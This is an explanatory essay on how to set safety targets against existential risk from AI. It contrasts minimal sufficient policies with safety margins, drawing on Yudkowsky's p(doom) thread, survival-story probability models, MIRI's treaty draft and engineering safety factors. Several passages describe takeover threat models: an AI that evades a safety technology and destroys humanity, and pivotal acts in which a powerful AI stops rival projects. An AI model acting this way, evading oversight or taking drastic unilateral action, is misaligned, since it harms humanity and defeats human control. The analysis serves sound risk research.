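# Safety Targets for Existential Risk: Minimum Thresholds or Safety Margins

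## What minimums, thresholds and safety margins are

A safety target states how much protection against a harm counts as enough. Engineers set such targets for bridges and dams, and regulators set them for aircraft. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or another event that permanently destroys most of humanity's future potential. There is no agreed safety target for existential catastrophe, and the people who work to prevent it disagree even about what form a target should take.

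In a thread on the social network X, Eliezer Yudkowsky asked his readers, "What is the minimum necessary and sufficient policy that you think would prevent extinction?" Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has long argued that advanced AI could kill everyone. He proposed the question as a replacement for "p(doom)", a person's estimate of the probability that AI ends in disaster, because he thought the answers would reveal more about how people believe the world works. Raemon (2025), in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, copied the thread to the discussion site LessWrong on 22 August 2025 without giving its original date.

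### Necessary, sufficient and minimal sufficient

An owner can keep a dog off the road by fencing the whole garden and latching the gate, or by keeping the dog indoors. Each plan is sufficient, meaning that the dog will stay off the road if the owner carries it out. Neither is necessary, because the other would also work.

The fence-and-latch plan is also minimal, meaning that it fails if either measure is removed. The dog would walk round the gate if there were no fence, and push through it if there were no latch. If the owner also keeps the dog indoors, the three measures are sufficient but not minimal, because the owner could drop any one of them and the dog would still be safe.

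A measure can also be necessary without being sufficient. If this particular dog has to live outdoors, and a fenced garden is the only way left to contain it, the fence becomes necessary, but it achieves nothing while the gate swings open. (The example also shows that necessity depends on the alternatives. The fence became necessary only when the house stopped being an option.)

A little notation makes this exact. Write $r(S)$ for the probability of catastrophe once people have carried out a set of measures $S$, and $\varepsilon$ for the highest probability they are willing to accept. Then:

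- $S$ is sufficient if $r(S) \le \varepsilon$.
- $S$ is minimal sufficient if it is sufficient and $r(S \setminus \{m\}) > \varepsilon$ for every measure $m$ in $S$, so that removing any one measure pushes the risk back above the limit.
- A measure $m$ is necessary if every sufficient set contains it.

The quantity $r(S)$ is the residual risk, the probability of catastrophe that remains after all the measures are in place.

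On these definitions, there may be no necessary measures. The owner's two plans have no measure in common, so nothing appears in every sufficient set. One commenter under *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* raised this objection to the wording of the question, asking whether any policy is both necessary and sufficient. A policy could be made to meet both conditions by listing many alternatives ("do any of the thirteen things that would work") or by being very vague. For the dog, "fence the garden, or keep it in, or do anything else that works" is both necessary and sufficient, but it only restates the goal. The commenter preferred to ask for "a minimal sufficient policy". That question is clearer, and the word "a" is important because there may be several such policies with nothing in common.

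A sufficient set is minimal if removing any part would make it insufficient. The minimum is the cheapest or smallest of all the sufficient sets, so a minimal set is not necessarily the minimum. Fencing the garden and keeping the dog indoors are both minimal, but one costs much more than the other.

The commenter 1a3orn objected that Yudkowsky seemed to want one policy, when the realistic path might be several policies that are each insufficient alone. Another reader answered that "X and Y" is itself a policy if X and Y are, which seems right and is why the definitions above use sets. 1a3orn also asked whose policy it would be, which is harder to answer. A United Nations treaty, a rule from American regulators and a change of mind among the leading people at the leading laboratories are all "policies", but no single actor can choose among all of them. A set of measures that would suffice if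 a group of governments adopted it may be useless advice to a charitable foundation.

Answers to the question range from no policy being needed to no policy being enough. Raemon's post allows "nothing" as an answer, because for someone who thinks the danger is already below $\varepsilon$, the empty set is sufficient and trivially minimal. One commenter, who believes that nobody could reliably control a superhuman AI even in principle, gave an answer that depended on how hard it is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. If AGI needs models several orders of magnitude larger than the current frontier, the minimum sufficient policy is a permanent worldwide halt, enforced by a joint military treaty between China and the United States. If somebody could adapt existing models into AGI with a training run costing less than $50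 million, then perhaps no policy is sufficient. The commenter's values and fear of losing control are the same in both cases, which differ only in how hard AGI is assumed to be to build.

### Four things a "minimum" can limit

Someone who asks for a minimum still has to say what it is a minimum of. For example, the council of a low-lying coastal district planning a sea dike has four separate choices to make.

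The scope of the goal is the range of harms that the dike should prevent. The council might care only that nobody drowns, or it might also want to keep the farmland dry. Effort is the money, land, clay and years of work that the district puts into the dike. Residual risk is the chance that the sea comes in anyway, say one in 10,000 in any given year. Confidence is how sure the council wants to be that this figure is correct.

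Residual risk and confidence look alike, and people often confuse them. Suppose the engineers have 150 years of tide records and must extrapolate to a flood far rarer than any on record. A dike built to their middle estimate has roughly even odds of being less safe than its official figure. A council that wants to be 95 percent sure of meeting a target of one in 10,000 has to build higher, even though the target stays the same.

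A person can demand little on some of these counts and a lot on others. A councillor might choose the narrowest scope (keep people alive and let the pastures flood), but demand high confidence and a residual risk as close to zero as possible, and then look for the cheapest dike that meets all of this. A farmer on the same council might want every field protected but accept a flood every fifty years. Both could truthfully say they want "the minimum necessary", but they would mean very different dikes.

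The word "minimum" can also mislead readers about how strict a target is. A minimum of effort, scope or confidence is the least demanding level, but a minimum of residual risk is the most demanding. "Minimising risk" and seeking "the minimum of safety" are therefore opposite aims.

Yudkowsky's wording fixes the scope at extinction and leaves the other choices more or less open. Extinction is narrower than existential catastrophe, which also covers a future in which people survive but have permanently lost control of what happens to them. Several commenters complained that "doom" can mean AI takeover, human extinction or the loss of all value in the future, and that these events have different probabilities. One described people who give a p(doom) of about 45 percent when they seem to hold a 20 percent probability of extinction and a 50 percent probability of takeover. A listener who took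 "doom" to mean extinction would overestimate their probability of extinction by more than a factor of two. A policy sufficient to prevent extinction might also do little about the other outcomes.

"Minimum" most naturally applies to effort, or to how much the policy demands of the world. On residual risk Yudkowsky gave no figure, and his readers filled the gap in incompatible ways:

- One asked outright whether he meant a policy that leaves a 50, 10, 1 or 0 percent probability of extinction.
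- Another guessed that "prevent" should mean bringing the risk from AI down to around the background risk of nuclear war.
- Someone else remembered Yudkowsky saying that he would take any solution with a probability of doom of 50 percent or less, though this commenter could not find where he had said it.
- A fourth reading used no number. It counted a policy as sufficient if, once governments had adopted it, preventing extinction from AI would no longer be at or near the top of civilisation's priorities.

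These readings differ widely. A policy that left a 40 percent chance of extinction would meet the half-remembered standard but fall far short of the nuclear one. The reading without a number has a different problem, as one reader pointed out. The largest problems seldom drop far down the list even when people handle them well, so a world could respond adequately to AI and still spend a large share of its resources on it.

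The words "you think" in the question let each respondent apply their own standard of confidence. A respondent who is 55 percent sure that a treaty would work could name the same treaty as one who is 99 percent sure, and their answers would not show the difference.

### Thresholds, margins and backups

The threshold is the level of protection at which catastrophe is just avoided. For the dike, it is the height of the highest water it will face during its working life. Nobody knows that height when construction starts, so the district works from an estimate.

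Suppose the estimated threshold is 5 metres and the district builds the dike to 6. The safety margin is the protection beyond the estimated threshold, here 1 metre. The safety factor is the ratio of the protection built to the estimated threshold, here 1.2. Engineers add this extra protection largely because loads and materials can turn out worse than expected. Both quantities are calculated from the estimate, which may be too low. If the water reaches 6.5 metres, the dike will be half a metre too low despite its 1-metre margin.

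In AI policy, "threshold" can also mean a capability threshold, the level of AI ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. People choose capability thresholds and can change them, whereas the threshold of protection is a fact about the world that they can only estimate. A developer could comply with every capability threshold in its rulebook and still fall short of the threshold of protection.

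Margins add more of the same protection. Redundancy adds spare safeguards, so that the rest suffice if one fails. A district that needs only one pump to drain itself has redundancy if it installs two. Defence in depth uses several different safeguards in sequence, such as an outer dike, an inner dike and an evacuation plan, each meant to hold if the earlier ones fail. A common-cause failure occurs when a single cause disables several safeguards at once, such as a storm that cuts the power to both pumps.

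A minimal sufficient set can include redundancy when its measures have only some probability of working. If every measure were certain to work or certain to fail, the set could have no redundancy, because by the definitions so far it has no part to spare.

Go back to the dog. Suppose the fence and latch fail on one day in 100, because someone forgets the gate, and keeping the dog indoors also fails on one day in 100. If the two failures have nothing to do with each other, the chance that both happen on a given day is

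$$\frac{1}{100} \times \frac{1}{100} = \frac{1}{10{,}000}.$$

An owner who will accept one escape in 50 days needs only one of the plans, and the other is a spare. An owner who will accept no more than one in 1,000 needs both. For that owner the fence, the latch and the closed front door together form a minimal sufficient set, because dropping any one of them takes the risk back to one in 100. The same backup is surplus for one owner and indispensable for the other, and the only difference is the value of $\varepsilon$. (The multiplication depends on the failures being unrelated. A visitor who leaves both the front door and the gate open is a common-cause failure, and then the true figure is worse than one in 10,000.)

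So a person can ask for the minimum and still end up with several layers of protection, if the residual risk they accept is low enough. Some of the disagreement over minimums and margins is about how much residual risk to accept, or how sure to be that the actual risk is no higher. The rest is about what the aim should be, and there are three main positions.

Advocates of a minimum argue that people should identify the least protection that would prevent catastrophe and aim for it. Advocates of a margin argue that asking for the least risks getting too little, so people should aim for a wide margin with several independent safeguards. Advocates of risk reduction reject fixed targets and judge each measure by how much it lowers the probability of catastrophe.

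## The case for asking what is necessary and sufficient

Yudkowsky says that he spent two decades telling people to stop trading "AI timelines", guesses at the year when AGI will arrive, at parties. Just as they seemed to listen, they took up p(doom) instead. In the thread that *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces, he made five complaints about the new habit:

1. The probability of doom depends on what people do about it, and the bare number leaves that out.
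2. People who give the same number may have wildly different models of the world.
3. The intuitions behind the number are rough, and forcing them into numerical form may distort them.
4. Most people have no training in calibration (making the things they call 20 percent likely happen about 20 percent of the time) or in prediction markets, so they cannot put much meaning into the number.
5. The number works socially as "some sort of weird astrological sign", which puts pressure on people who ought to be thinking freely about the facts.

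Better training would answer the complaint about calibration, but a single number would still leave out important information. Suppose a forecaster expects a 5 percent chance of doom with a treaty and a 35 percent chance without one, and thinks there is a 50 percent chance of a treaty. Her p(doom) is 20 percent. A colleague who thinks treaties make no difference may also say 20 percent. A government deciding whether to sign the treaty needs to know whether it would reduce the risk, and it can't learn that from either forecaster's p(doom).

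Experts' estimates also differ widely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares the answers of AI models with those of 1,321 AI researchers. The researchers' median was 5 percent and their mean 16.2 percent, and the middle 90 percent of their answers ran from 0 to 70 percent. They may disagree about how fast AI will improve, whether governments will act, or how hard it is to give AI systems goals compatible with human survival (the alignment problem), but the percentages alone don't show which.

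Some of Yudkowsky's readers defended numbers. One thought "What's your P(AI takeover)?" a perfectly reasonable question, and said the most valuable figures are conditional: the chance of a bad outcome given certain facts about AI and a certain strategy for dealing with it. Such figures would answer the complaint about actions without giving up probabilities. Another reader liked being able to check several numbers against each other for consistency. A sceptic replied by analogy that if two people at a party each announce that their data average seven, they will probably think they agree, even if their datasets have no figure in common.

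### What a named policy reveals

Calling a policy sufficient commits a person to a view of what causes the danger. Suppose two people both put p(doom) at 30 percent. Asked for a sufficient policy, one says that every country must stop training larger models. She presumably thinks that the capability itself is dangerous and that no available technique would make it safe. The other says that AI companies must protect their models from theft and check who uses them. He is worried about criminals and trusts the companies to control what they build. They now have a specific disagreement to discuss, which was not apparent from their identical estimates.

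One commenter defended the question by comparing it to asking what it would take to fix a broken door, where the answer is to replace the broken hinge. It would be true but unhelpful to object that a new hinge only has a certain probability of fixing the door. Prevention is a matter of degree, but the person asking wanted to know which part was broken. Another commenter replied that the comparison fails because fixing a door is so much easier than predicting the future.

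The comparison seems sound for diagnosing a problem but weak for testing a solution. A carpenter who has replaced the hinge can swing the door to see whether it works, but if a policy to prevent extinction fails, nobody can try another. Someone's answer to Yudkowsky's question therefore shows what they believe causes the danger, but gives little evidence that they are right.

Supporters also claim that discussing concrete policies helps people find agreement they miss when they talk about values and beliefs. The commenter who made this point had been arguing unsuccessfully with a man about the value of free speech. When the commenter described the mechanisms they would like to see on social media, the two quickly agreed on what to do. The commenter expected the same to happen if people asked each other for their preferred policies on existential risk. This is a single anecdote about another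 subject, but people with different fears could plausibly support the same measure.

If someone who fears mass unemployment and someone who fears extinction both support a halt to AI development, their shared policy does not show that they have different models of the risk. Asking each of them for a *minimal* policy helps, because they have to say which parts they could do without. For example, only the person worried about jobs could exempt military research from the halt.

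### Why a smaller goal may be safer

Asking about the minimum helps to find out what people think, and Yudkowsky has also argued that a smaller goal is safer to pursue. *Minimality principle*, an entry on the AI alignment wiki Arbital that he last edited in October 2017, considers the position of those who build the first AGI. Their own system may destroy the world, and so may the systems that other people build soon afterwards. The entry argues that, since each increase in the power of an AI makes it more dangerous, the first AGI should carry out the least dangerous plan that stops the next ones from destroying the world six months later.

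"Least dangerous" describes the thinking a plan requires from the AI. A plan with few alarming physical steps could still require the AI to search for strategies across every field of knowledge, which Yudkowsky considers dangerous. He would apply the same rule inside the system. Most routine operations would search within one domain, and wider searches would be rare, visible to the programmers and allowed only with their permission.

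The dike in the earlier example works differently. Adding clay to a dike does not raise the sea, so extra height costs money but does not increase the danger. In Yudkowsky's picture, the tool that provides the protection is also a source of the risk. Let $c$ be the power of the first AGI, $a(c)$ the probability that it kills everyone, and $c^*$ the least power that would allow it to stop later projects. Suppose, as a simplification, that a later project is certain to destroy the world if the first AGI is too weak to prevent it. The residual risk is then

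$$r(c) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c < c^* \\ a(c) & \text{if } c \ge c^* \end{cases}$$

If $a(c)$ rises with $c$, the risk is lowest at $c^*$. Minimising power and minimising residual risk usually conflict, but here they lead to the same choice. This result depends on knowing $c^*$, because builders who aim for the minimum and fall slightly short lose everything.

In *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons why he expects AGI to kill everyone, Yudkowsky argues that someone needs to perform a "pivotal act", one that stops everyone else from building a world-destroying AGI. The computer chips that train AI are everywhere, and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. He expects five other developers to be able to destroy the world two years after the leading developer can. Restraint by the leaders would only delay this unless hardware and software progress both stopped worldwide. He argues that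 building a weak, harmless AI does not help either, because it would not prevent a rival laboratory from destroying the world six months later.

His standard example of a pivotal act is to "burn all GPUs", the chips in question. He does not recommend this, and says it mildly overestimates the power required, so it is not quite the minimal pivotal task. He also says there are no weak pivotal acts, meaning ones an AI could perform while too weak to be dangerous. In his view, an AI strong enough to stop every other project is strong enough to kill people if its goals are wrong, so even the smallest sufficient task is very large.

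A minimal goal can also leave a very high residual risk. Yudkowsky writes in *AGI Ruin* that he would accept an AGI that could carry out a pivotal task with less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people, an outcome that could still fall short of extinction. Few public authorities would call such odds safe. He would accept them because he thinks everyone will almost certainly die otherwise. In his view, nearly all the difficulty therefore lies in achieving any real chance of survivors, and anyone who got that far could probably bring the risk below 5 percent with slightly more effort.

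### Listing the ways to survive

Yudkowsky allowed that the factual questions about AI ought "finally and at the very end" to add up to a guess. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, show one way to reach it. The three philosophers begin by listing the ways in which humanity could survive AI over the next few thousand years:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
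- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it extremely powerful.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI arrives, but its goals prevent it from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable any AI that has the goal of destroying humanity.

In their model, one of these "survival stories" coming true is enough, so each is sufficient and none is necessary. They count humanity as destroyed if it goes extinct, nearly goes extinct or loses the ability to make meaningful choices. This happens only if all four stories fail. With $T$, $C$, $A$ and $O$ for the four successes, and $\neg$ for "not", the probability is

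$$P(\text{doom}) = P(\neg T)\times P(\neg C \mid \neg T)\times P(\neg A \mid \neg T, \neg C)\times P(\neg O \mid \neg T, \neg C, \neg A).$$

Each factor after the first is the chance that one story fails, given that the ones before it have failed. A pessimist who gives every story a 10 percent chance at its turn has four failures at 0.9 each:

$$0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.6561,$$

or about 66 percent. Cappelen and colleagues work through several other characters in the same way.

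| Character | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | P(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

(The middle columns give the chance that each story succeeds after the earlier ones have failed.)

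Modest disagreements about each story's chance become very large disagreements about the overall probability of destruction. The pessimist's figure is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. The paper mistakenly describes this as a difference in the chance of *survival*, where the optimist's figure is only about 2.9 times the pessimist's. It also miscalculates one end of the range for a "hesitant pessimist", who gives each story a chance of between 5 and 25 percent. The paper puts P(doom) between roughly 24 and 81 percent, but $0.75^4$ is about 0.32, so the lower end should be about 32 percent.

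Neither slip affects the main use of the method, which is to show where people disagree and what each of them should do. Someone relying on a technical plateau has little to do, while someone relying on oversight should fund tools that detect and disable dangerous AI. Someone relying on alignment has reason to treat AI systems as partners as well as to fund technical research. The advice can even conflict, because making one survival story more likely can make another less likely. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because the disaster never happens, nobody bans further development, and in 2040 a stronger AI evades the technology and destroys humanity.

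Their critics disagree about which way the estimates are biased. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that they may be too low, because the stories depend on each other. The best means of overseeing powerful AI may be other AI, which would work only if alignment had succeeded. Suppose a person who knows nothing gives each story an even chance, and so arrives at 6.25 percent. If half of the possible methods of oversight rely on aligned AI, the chance that oversight succeeds after alignment has failed drops from 50 to 25 percent, and the total becomes

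$$0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.75 = 9.375\%.$$

That is half again as high, although Grossi gives the increase as roughly a third. Also treating a ban as a method of oversight brings the figure to about 10.4 percent. This criticism does not invalidate the formula, since its factors are already conditional. Grossi shows how easily people fill in a conditional probability as if it were unconditional.

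Dung, by contrast, argues in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe* (2025) that the method may overestimate the probability of doom because it overlooks ways to survive, including futures with many superhuman AI systems. In some of those futures, aligned systems hold the misaligned ones in check. Cappelen and colleagues accepted this as a possible fifth story and agreed that in principle their model gives an upper bound. They doubt that the overestimate is large. By analogy, they say, someone who lists the obvious reasons a friend might miss a party will seldom leave out the real one.

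Unlike a party, the arrival of superhuman AI is unfamiliar, so the list of stories may be incomplete. In Grossi's calculation, adding one catch-all story with an even chance of success halves the moderate optimist's figure to 3.125 percent. If the catch-all contains four separate stories, each with an even chance, the figure falls to 0.39 percent. Nobody knows how many unlisted stories there are, so the upper bound may be far from the true probability. It is also an upper bound only if the estimates for the listed stories are not too optimistic.

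Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, raises a different difficulty, which is that harm from AI could accumulate. Banks can weaken a financial system for years before a shock brings it down, and widespread dependence on ordinary AI could weaken societies in the same way. A technical plateau would then not be enough to save them. Cappelen and colleagues replied that an AI able to cause extinction over hundreds of years is too powerful to count as a technical plateau. This reply keeps the model consistent but makes a technical plateau harder to reach, which should raise the first factor.

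Grossi adds that pursuing one story can change the odds of the next. If governments attempt a ban, research may lose funding, and if the ban then fails, people may have to control a powerful AI with outdated methods. Anyone using the list to choose a policy therefore has to estimate each factor again for every policy.

### One full answer, from MIRI

Yudkowsky's own institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has since come close to fully answering his question. MIRI began as a technical research organisation and turned towards policy and public communication from mid-2023 (*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, 2025). Its Technical Governance Team later drafted a treaty to halt progress towards artificial superintelligence (ASI), which is AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial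 Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) explain why they consider the treaty's main parts necessary, and say they believe it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once.

The United States and China would lead a coalition that aims to include every country. The treaty prohibits training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) and requires approval and monitoring for those between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$. Smaller runs need no permission. Nobody may keep more computing power than 16 H100s provide outside a monitored facility. The H100 is a widely used AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The treaty also restricts research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or make violations harder to detect.

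To show that the main parts are needed, Scher and colleagues consider cheaper plans and say what would go wrong.

| Cheaper plan | What Scher and colleagues expect |
|---|---|
| Only the United States pauses | The nearest Chinese company catches up in around six months |
| The United States and China pause, without global enforcement | The next closest developer catches up, probably in a couple of years |
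| Training limits without restrictions on research | Better algorithms eventually make ordinary consumer computers dangerous |
| Monitoring of new chips only | Existing chips could supply a hidden data centre |
| A halt of about five years | Risk may fall substantially, but perhaps not by enough |

The necessity of research restrictions follows from a trend that the paper cites. The computation needed to reach a given level of AI ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about $4\times10^{24}$ FLOP to train, four times the proposed limit. If the trend continued, a developer could match it within the limit after

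$$\frac{\ln 4}{\ln 3} \approx 1.3 \text{ years}.$$

On the same trend, in about two and a half years a single chip could do the work that once needed 16. If research continued, fixed hardware limits would soon stop protecting anyone.

The limits already make some allowance for uncertainty. Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous abilities, and that setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low. They therefore set it slightly below the scale of several models that were near the frontier when they wrote. For the same reason, the treaty allows for a halt of decades, though alignment may prove easier than they fear. In the terms defined earlier, they try to keep the list of measures minimal while building a safety margin into the numbers.

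Scher and colleagues leave out some available safety margins. Their treaty lets existing AI chips keep running, so a country that broke the agreement might build ASI quickly. Dismantling the chips and the factories that make them could make that take a decade or more, which would give other countries time to intervene. Scher and colleagues chose the more permissive version to preserve the benefits of current AI and make the treaty politically acceptable, and they admit they may not have found the best balance. They also warn that the treaty relies on AI progress continuing to need large amounts of computation.

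The treaty's drafters give no figure for the risk that would remain under it, but they call a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable. This sounds far stricter than Yudkowsky's willingness to accept almost even odds of a billion deaths, but the same person could hold both standards, because the risk worth accepting depends on the alternatives. Yudkowsky was describing an AGI built in a world he thought was heading for near-certain extinction, while the drafters were comparing a 10 percent risk with a halt they believe governments could carry out.

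### Objections to the question and to pivotal acts

The treaty also helps answer 1a3orn, who had asked whose policy Yudkowsky meant and why there should be only one. Scher and colleagues name the governments that would have to act, and their single policy combines measures that would each fail alone. They also describe stages leading up to the full agreement, because they saw no political will for it when they wrote. But the treaty is much less useful to a charity deciding what to do this year than to a head of government.

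1a3orn also suspected that the question draws attention to dramatic actions, as talk of pivotal acts arguably does. The objection has some force, because an answer includes small measures only as parts of a complete plan and leaves out useful measures that belong to no such plan. Supporters can reply that the question does not presuppose a dramatic answer, since "nothing" is allowed and someone who expects a technical plateau could say it. A person who believes that only a worldwide halt would work will name something drastic because of that belief, not because of the question.

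Another objection was that a person's policy follows from their model of the world, so people asked about policy end up discussing conclusions when they should be discussing causes. 1a3orn thought the question might be more useful for building coalitions, which seemed to be MIRI's aim by then. The best reply is to also ask what would go wrong without each part of the policy. The treaty's drafters explained why research restrictions were needed, and their explanation includes a claim about algorithms that others can check.

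In 2022, the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch criticised pivotal acts, arguing that a laboratory which plans to shut down its rivals by force gives them reason to distrust it and race against it. He also argued that even if the world needs a decisive change in how it controls AI, it does not follow that one developer must make that change in a single act. Many institutions could make it together, including governments that regulate computer hardware.

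*AGI Ruin* offers the basis for a reply. Yudkowsky thinks that publicly acceptable uses of AI, such as improving public debate, would not stop the next developer, and that joint restraint only gains time unless progress in hardware and algorithms halts everywhere. The treaty attempts such a halt. It has much the same goal as a pivotal act but pursues it through an agreement between states, which avoids the unilateral plan that Critch objected to. Some coercion remains, because if a country tried to build ASI, the coalition would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to other means of disrupting the project. A country outside the agreement might see the coalition much as a rival laboratory would see a developer planning a pivotal act.

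## The case for safety margins and redundancy

The commenter under *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* who thought fixing a door much easier than predicting the future also rejected Yudkowsky's question, writing that "there is no virtue in doing the minimum necessary to prevent extinction." The commenter compared it to asking, in 1875, 1920, 1945 or 2025, for the minimum necessary and sufficient policy to stop Germany invading France in the next 50 years, and thought it would be better to ask which policies best support peace between the two countries, and how.

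The comment contains two claims: that nobody can know the minimum in advance, and that the minimum is the wrong thing to want.

History supports the claim that nobody can know the minimum needed for safety. The Treaty of Versailles, which came into force in 1920, limited the German army to 100,000 men and kept it out of the Rhineland, next to France. A French minister at the time could reasonably have thought this enough, but Germany invaded in 1940. In 1945, after three German invasions in 75 years, a minister might have thought that only permanent occupation would be enough. But West Germany had its own army again from 1955, and no invasion followed.

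An advocate of minimums could reply that the treaty might have been sufficient if governments had enforced it. That may be true, but the minister in 1920 could not know how firmly later governments would enforce it, and he needed a policy that would last through 50 years of slumps and changes of government.

The claim that the minimum is the wrong thing to want is harder to defend by itself. If the coastal district knew for certain that the sea would never rise above 5 metres, a 5-metre dike would keep people as dry as a 6-metre one, and the sixth metre would be wasted clay. A margin against extinction would be equally pointless if everyone knew exactly where the threshold was. The objection to wanting the minimum therefore rests mostly on not knowing it. (It keeps some force for anyone who also cares about lesser disasters, because a policy that only just prevents extinction might still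 allow a war that kills billions.)

When the threshold is uncertain, the stakes are a reason to set the safety target too high rather than too low. A district that builds its flood defences too high wastes money but can build lower next time, whereas nobody can correct a mistake that ends in extinction. How far to overshoot is a separate problem, but engineers have long added more protection than their calculations require.

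### What safety factors are for

Sven Ove Hansson's *Safe Design* (2006) describes four practices that many branches of engineering share. Inherently safe design removes a hazard instead of containing it, as when a builder uses fireproof materials. A treaty that kept anyone from building superintelligence would be another example. Negative feedback shuts a system down when something goes wrong. For example, a train stops if its driver falls asleep and lets go of the handle. The other two practices are safety factors and multiple independent safety barriers, also called defence in depth.

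According to standard accounts of structural mechanics, which Hansson summarises, safety factors compensate for five sources of failure:

1. loads higher than the designers foresaw;
2. materials worse than they foresaw;
3. an imperfect theory of how the structure fails;
4. ways of failing that nobody knows about;
5. human error, for example in the design.

Engineers can measure how loads and materials vary, so probabilities are often useful for describing them. But even here, data are lacking where they matter most. Suppose tests show that a type of cable holds 100 tonnes on average, with a standard deviation of 20 tonnes. Two common distributions, the gamma and the lognormal, might each describe its strength, and there may be too few tests to tell which fits better.

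| Chance that a cable fails to hold | Gamma curve | Lognormal curve |
|---|---|---|
| 80 tonnes | 15.7% | 15.2% |
| 40 tonnes | about 1 in 21,000 | about 1 in 340,000 |

The curves nearly match for moderately weak cables, but they differ by a factor of about 16 for cables weak enough to bring a bridge down. Hansson cites this problem as a major reason engineers often use safety factors for hazards they would, in theory, prefer to analyse with probabilities.

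An engineer can test a hundred cables to estimate how likely one is to fail, but the probabilities of mistaken theories, unknown failure mechanisms and human error are harder to estimate. She can't test a sample of mechanisms that nobody has thought of, and she can't easily correct a calculation for the chance that it is wrong. A safety factor of 2 still helps, because a bridge that can carry twice its expected load has some spare strength whatever the source of the mistake.

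Toxicologists use the same method. If mice show no ill effects from 50 milligrams of a chemical per kilogram of body weight, a toxicologist may divide by 10 because people may be more sensitive than mice, and by 10 again because some people are more sensitive than others. The resulting limit is 0.5 milligrams per kilogram. Clausen and Cantwell, in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, point out that the customary 10 can be too small. If researchers learned that a substance affected people much more strongly than rats, they would need a larger factor even though they would be less uncertain than before.

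Clausen and Cantwell tentatively class such rules as "satisficing", which means settling for an option that is good enough. Their example is the advice to drive at least three seconds behind the car in front. Four seconds would be safer, but drivers settle for three because it is safe enough and they also want to get where they are going. So people who favour margins also have to decide how much safety is enough, but unlike advocates of a minimum, they include an allowance for their own mistakes.

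Doorn and Hansson (2011) concluded in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?* that safety factors and probabilistic risk assessment complement each other. In probabilistic assessment, engineers estimate the probabilities of failures and the damage they would do. This method is particularly good for setting priorities and for judging how much a safety measure helps, but in most applications there is too much uncertainty for it to give an objective probability of failure. Safety factors cover the dangers to which nobody can assign a meaningful probability. For a dike, the probabilistic assessment might show that the district should strengthen the eastern end first, and the safety factor would add height along the whole length in case the assessment had missed something.

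### Lifeboats for an unsinkable ship

The *Titanic* had sixteen compartments designed to be watertight and could float with four of them flooded. People believed it could not sink, so it carried lifeboats for only about half of those on board. About 1,500 people died when it sank in April 1912.

Hansson imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. One analysis shows that the probability of sinking is incredibly low. Another shows that lifeboats would cost more than $1,000 million for each life they could be expected to save, and that the same money could save far more lives elsewhere. Hansson thinks a good engineer should include the lifeboats anyway, because the calculations may be wrong, and if they are, the result may be disastrous.

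Sweden's plan for nuclear waste follows the same reasoning. Engineers will seal the waste in copper canisters, surround them with clay and bury them deep in rock chosen to slow any leak. Hansson writes that the usual standards of probabilistic analysis would not require all of these barriers. But if the copper fails for a reason that nobody included in the calculations, the clay may still hold the waste.

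An economist could object that this argument has no stopping point. If possible mistakes justify one set of lifeboats, they might justify a second in case the first is faulty, and then a third. The money for each set has other uses, some of which would certainly save lives. Hansson offers no rule for when to stop. To find one, the engineer needs at least a rough idea of how likely the calculations are to be wrong and how dangerous the ship would be if they were.

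### The chance that the calculation is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, supply a formula for this. When a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, they argue, it really gives the probability *if the report's argument is sound*. Let $X$ be the catastrophe and $A$ the event that the argument is sound. The full probability is then

$$P(X) = P(A)\,P(X \mid A) + P(\neg A)\,P(X \mid \neg A).$$

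The report provides only $P(X \mid A)$. The reader has to estimate how likely the argument is to be flawed, and how likely the catastrophe is if so. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, and a 1 percent risk of catastrophe if there is one. Then

$$P(X) = 0.999 \times 10^{-9} + 0.001 \times 0.01 \approx 0.00001,$$

or about 1 in 100,000. That is 10,000 times the figure in the report, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the report is wrong.

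A much lower calculated probability would hardly change the result. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts a talk in which the physicist Mangano spoke of probabilities below $10^{-40}$ that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole that destroyed the Earth. For a reader with the same doubts about the argument, replacing one in a billion with $10^{-40}$ would still give about 1 in 100,000.

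A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Mistakes also happen when the stakes are high and the science is good. In 1954 the designers of the American nuclear test Castle Bravo predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. Fallout from the test killed a Japanese fisherman.

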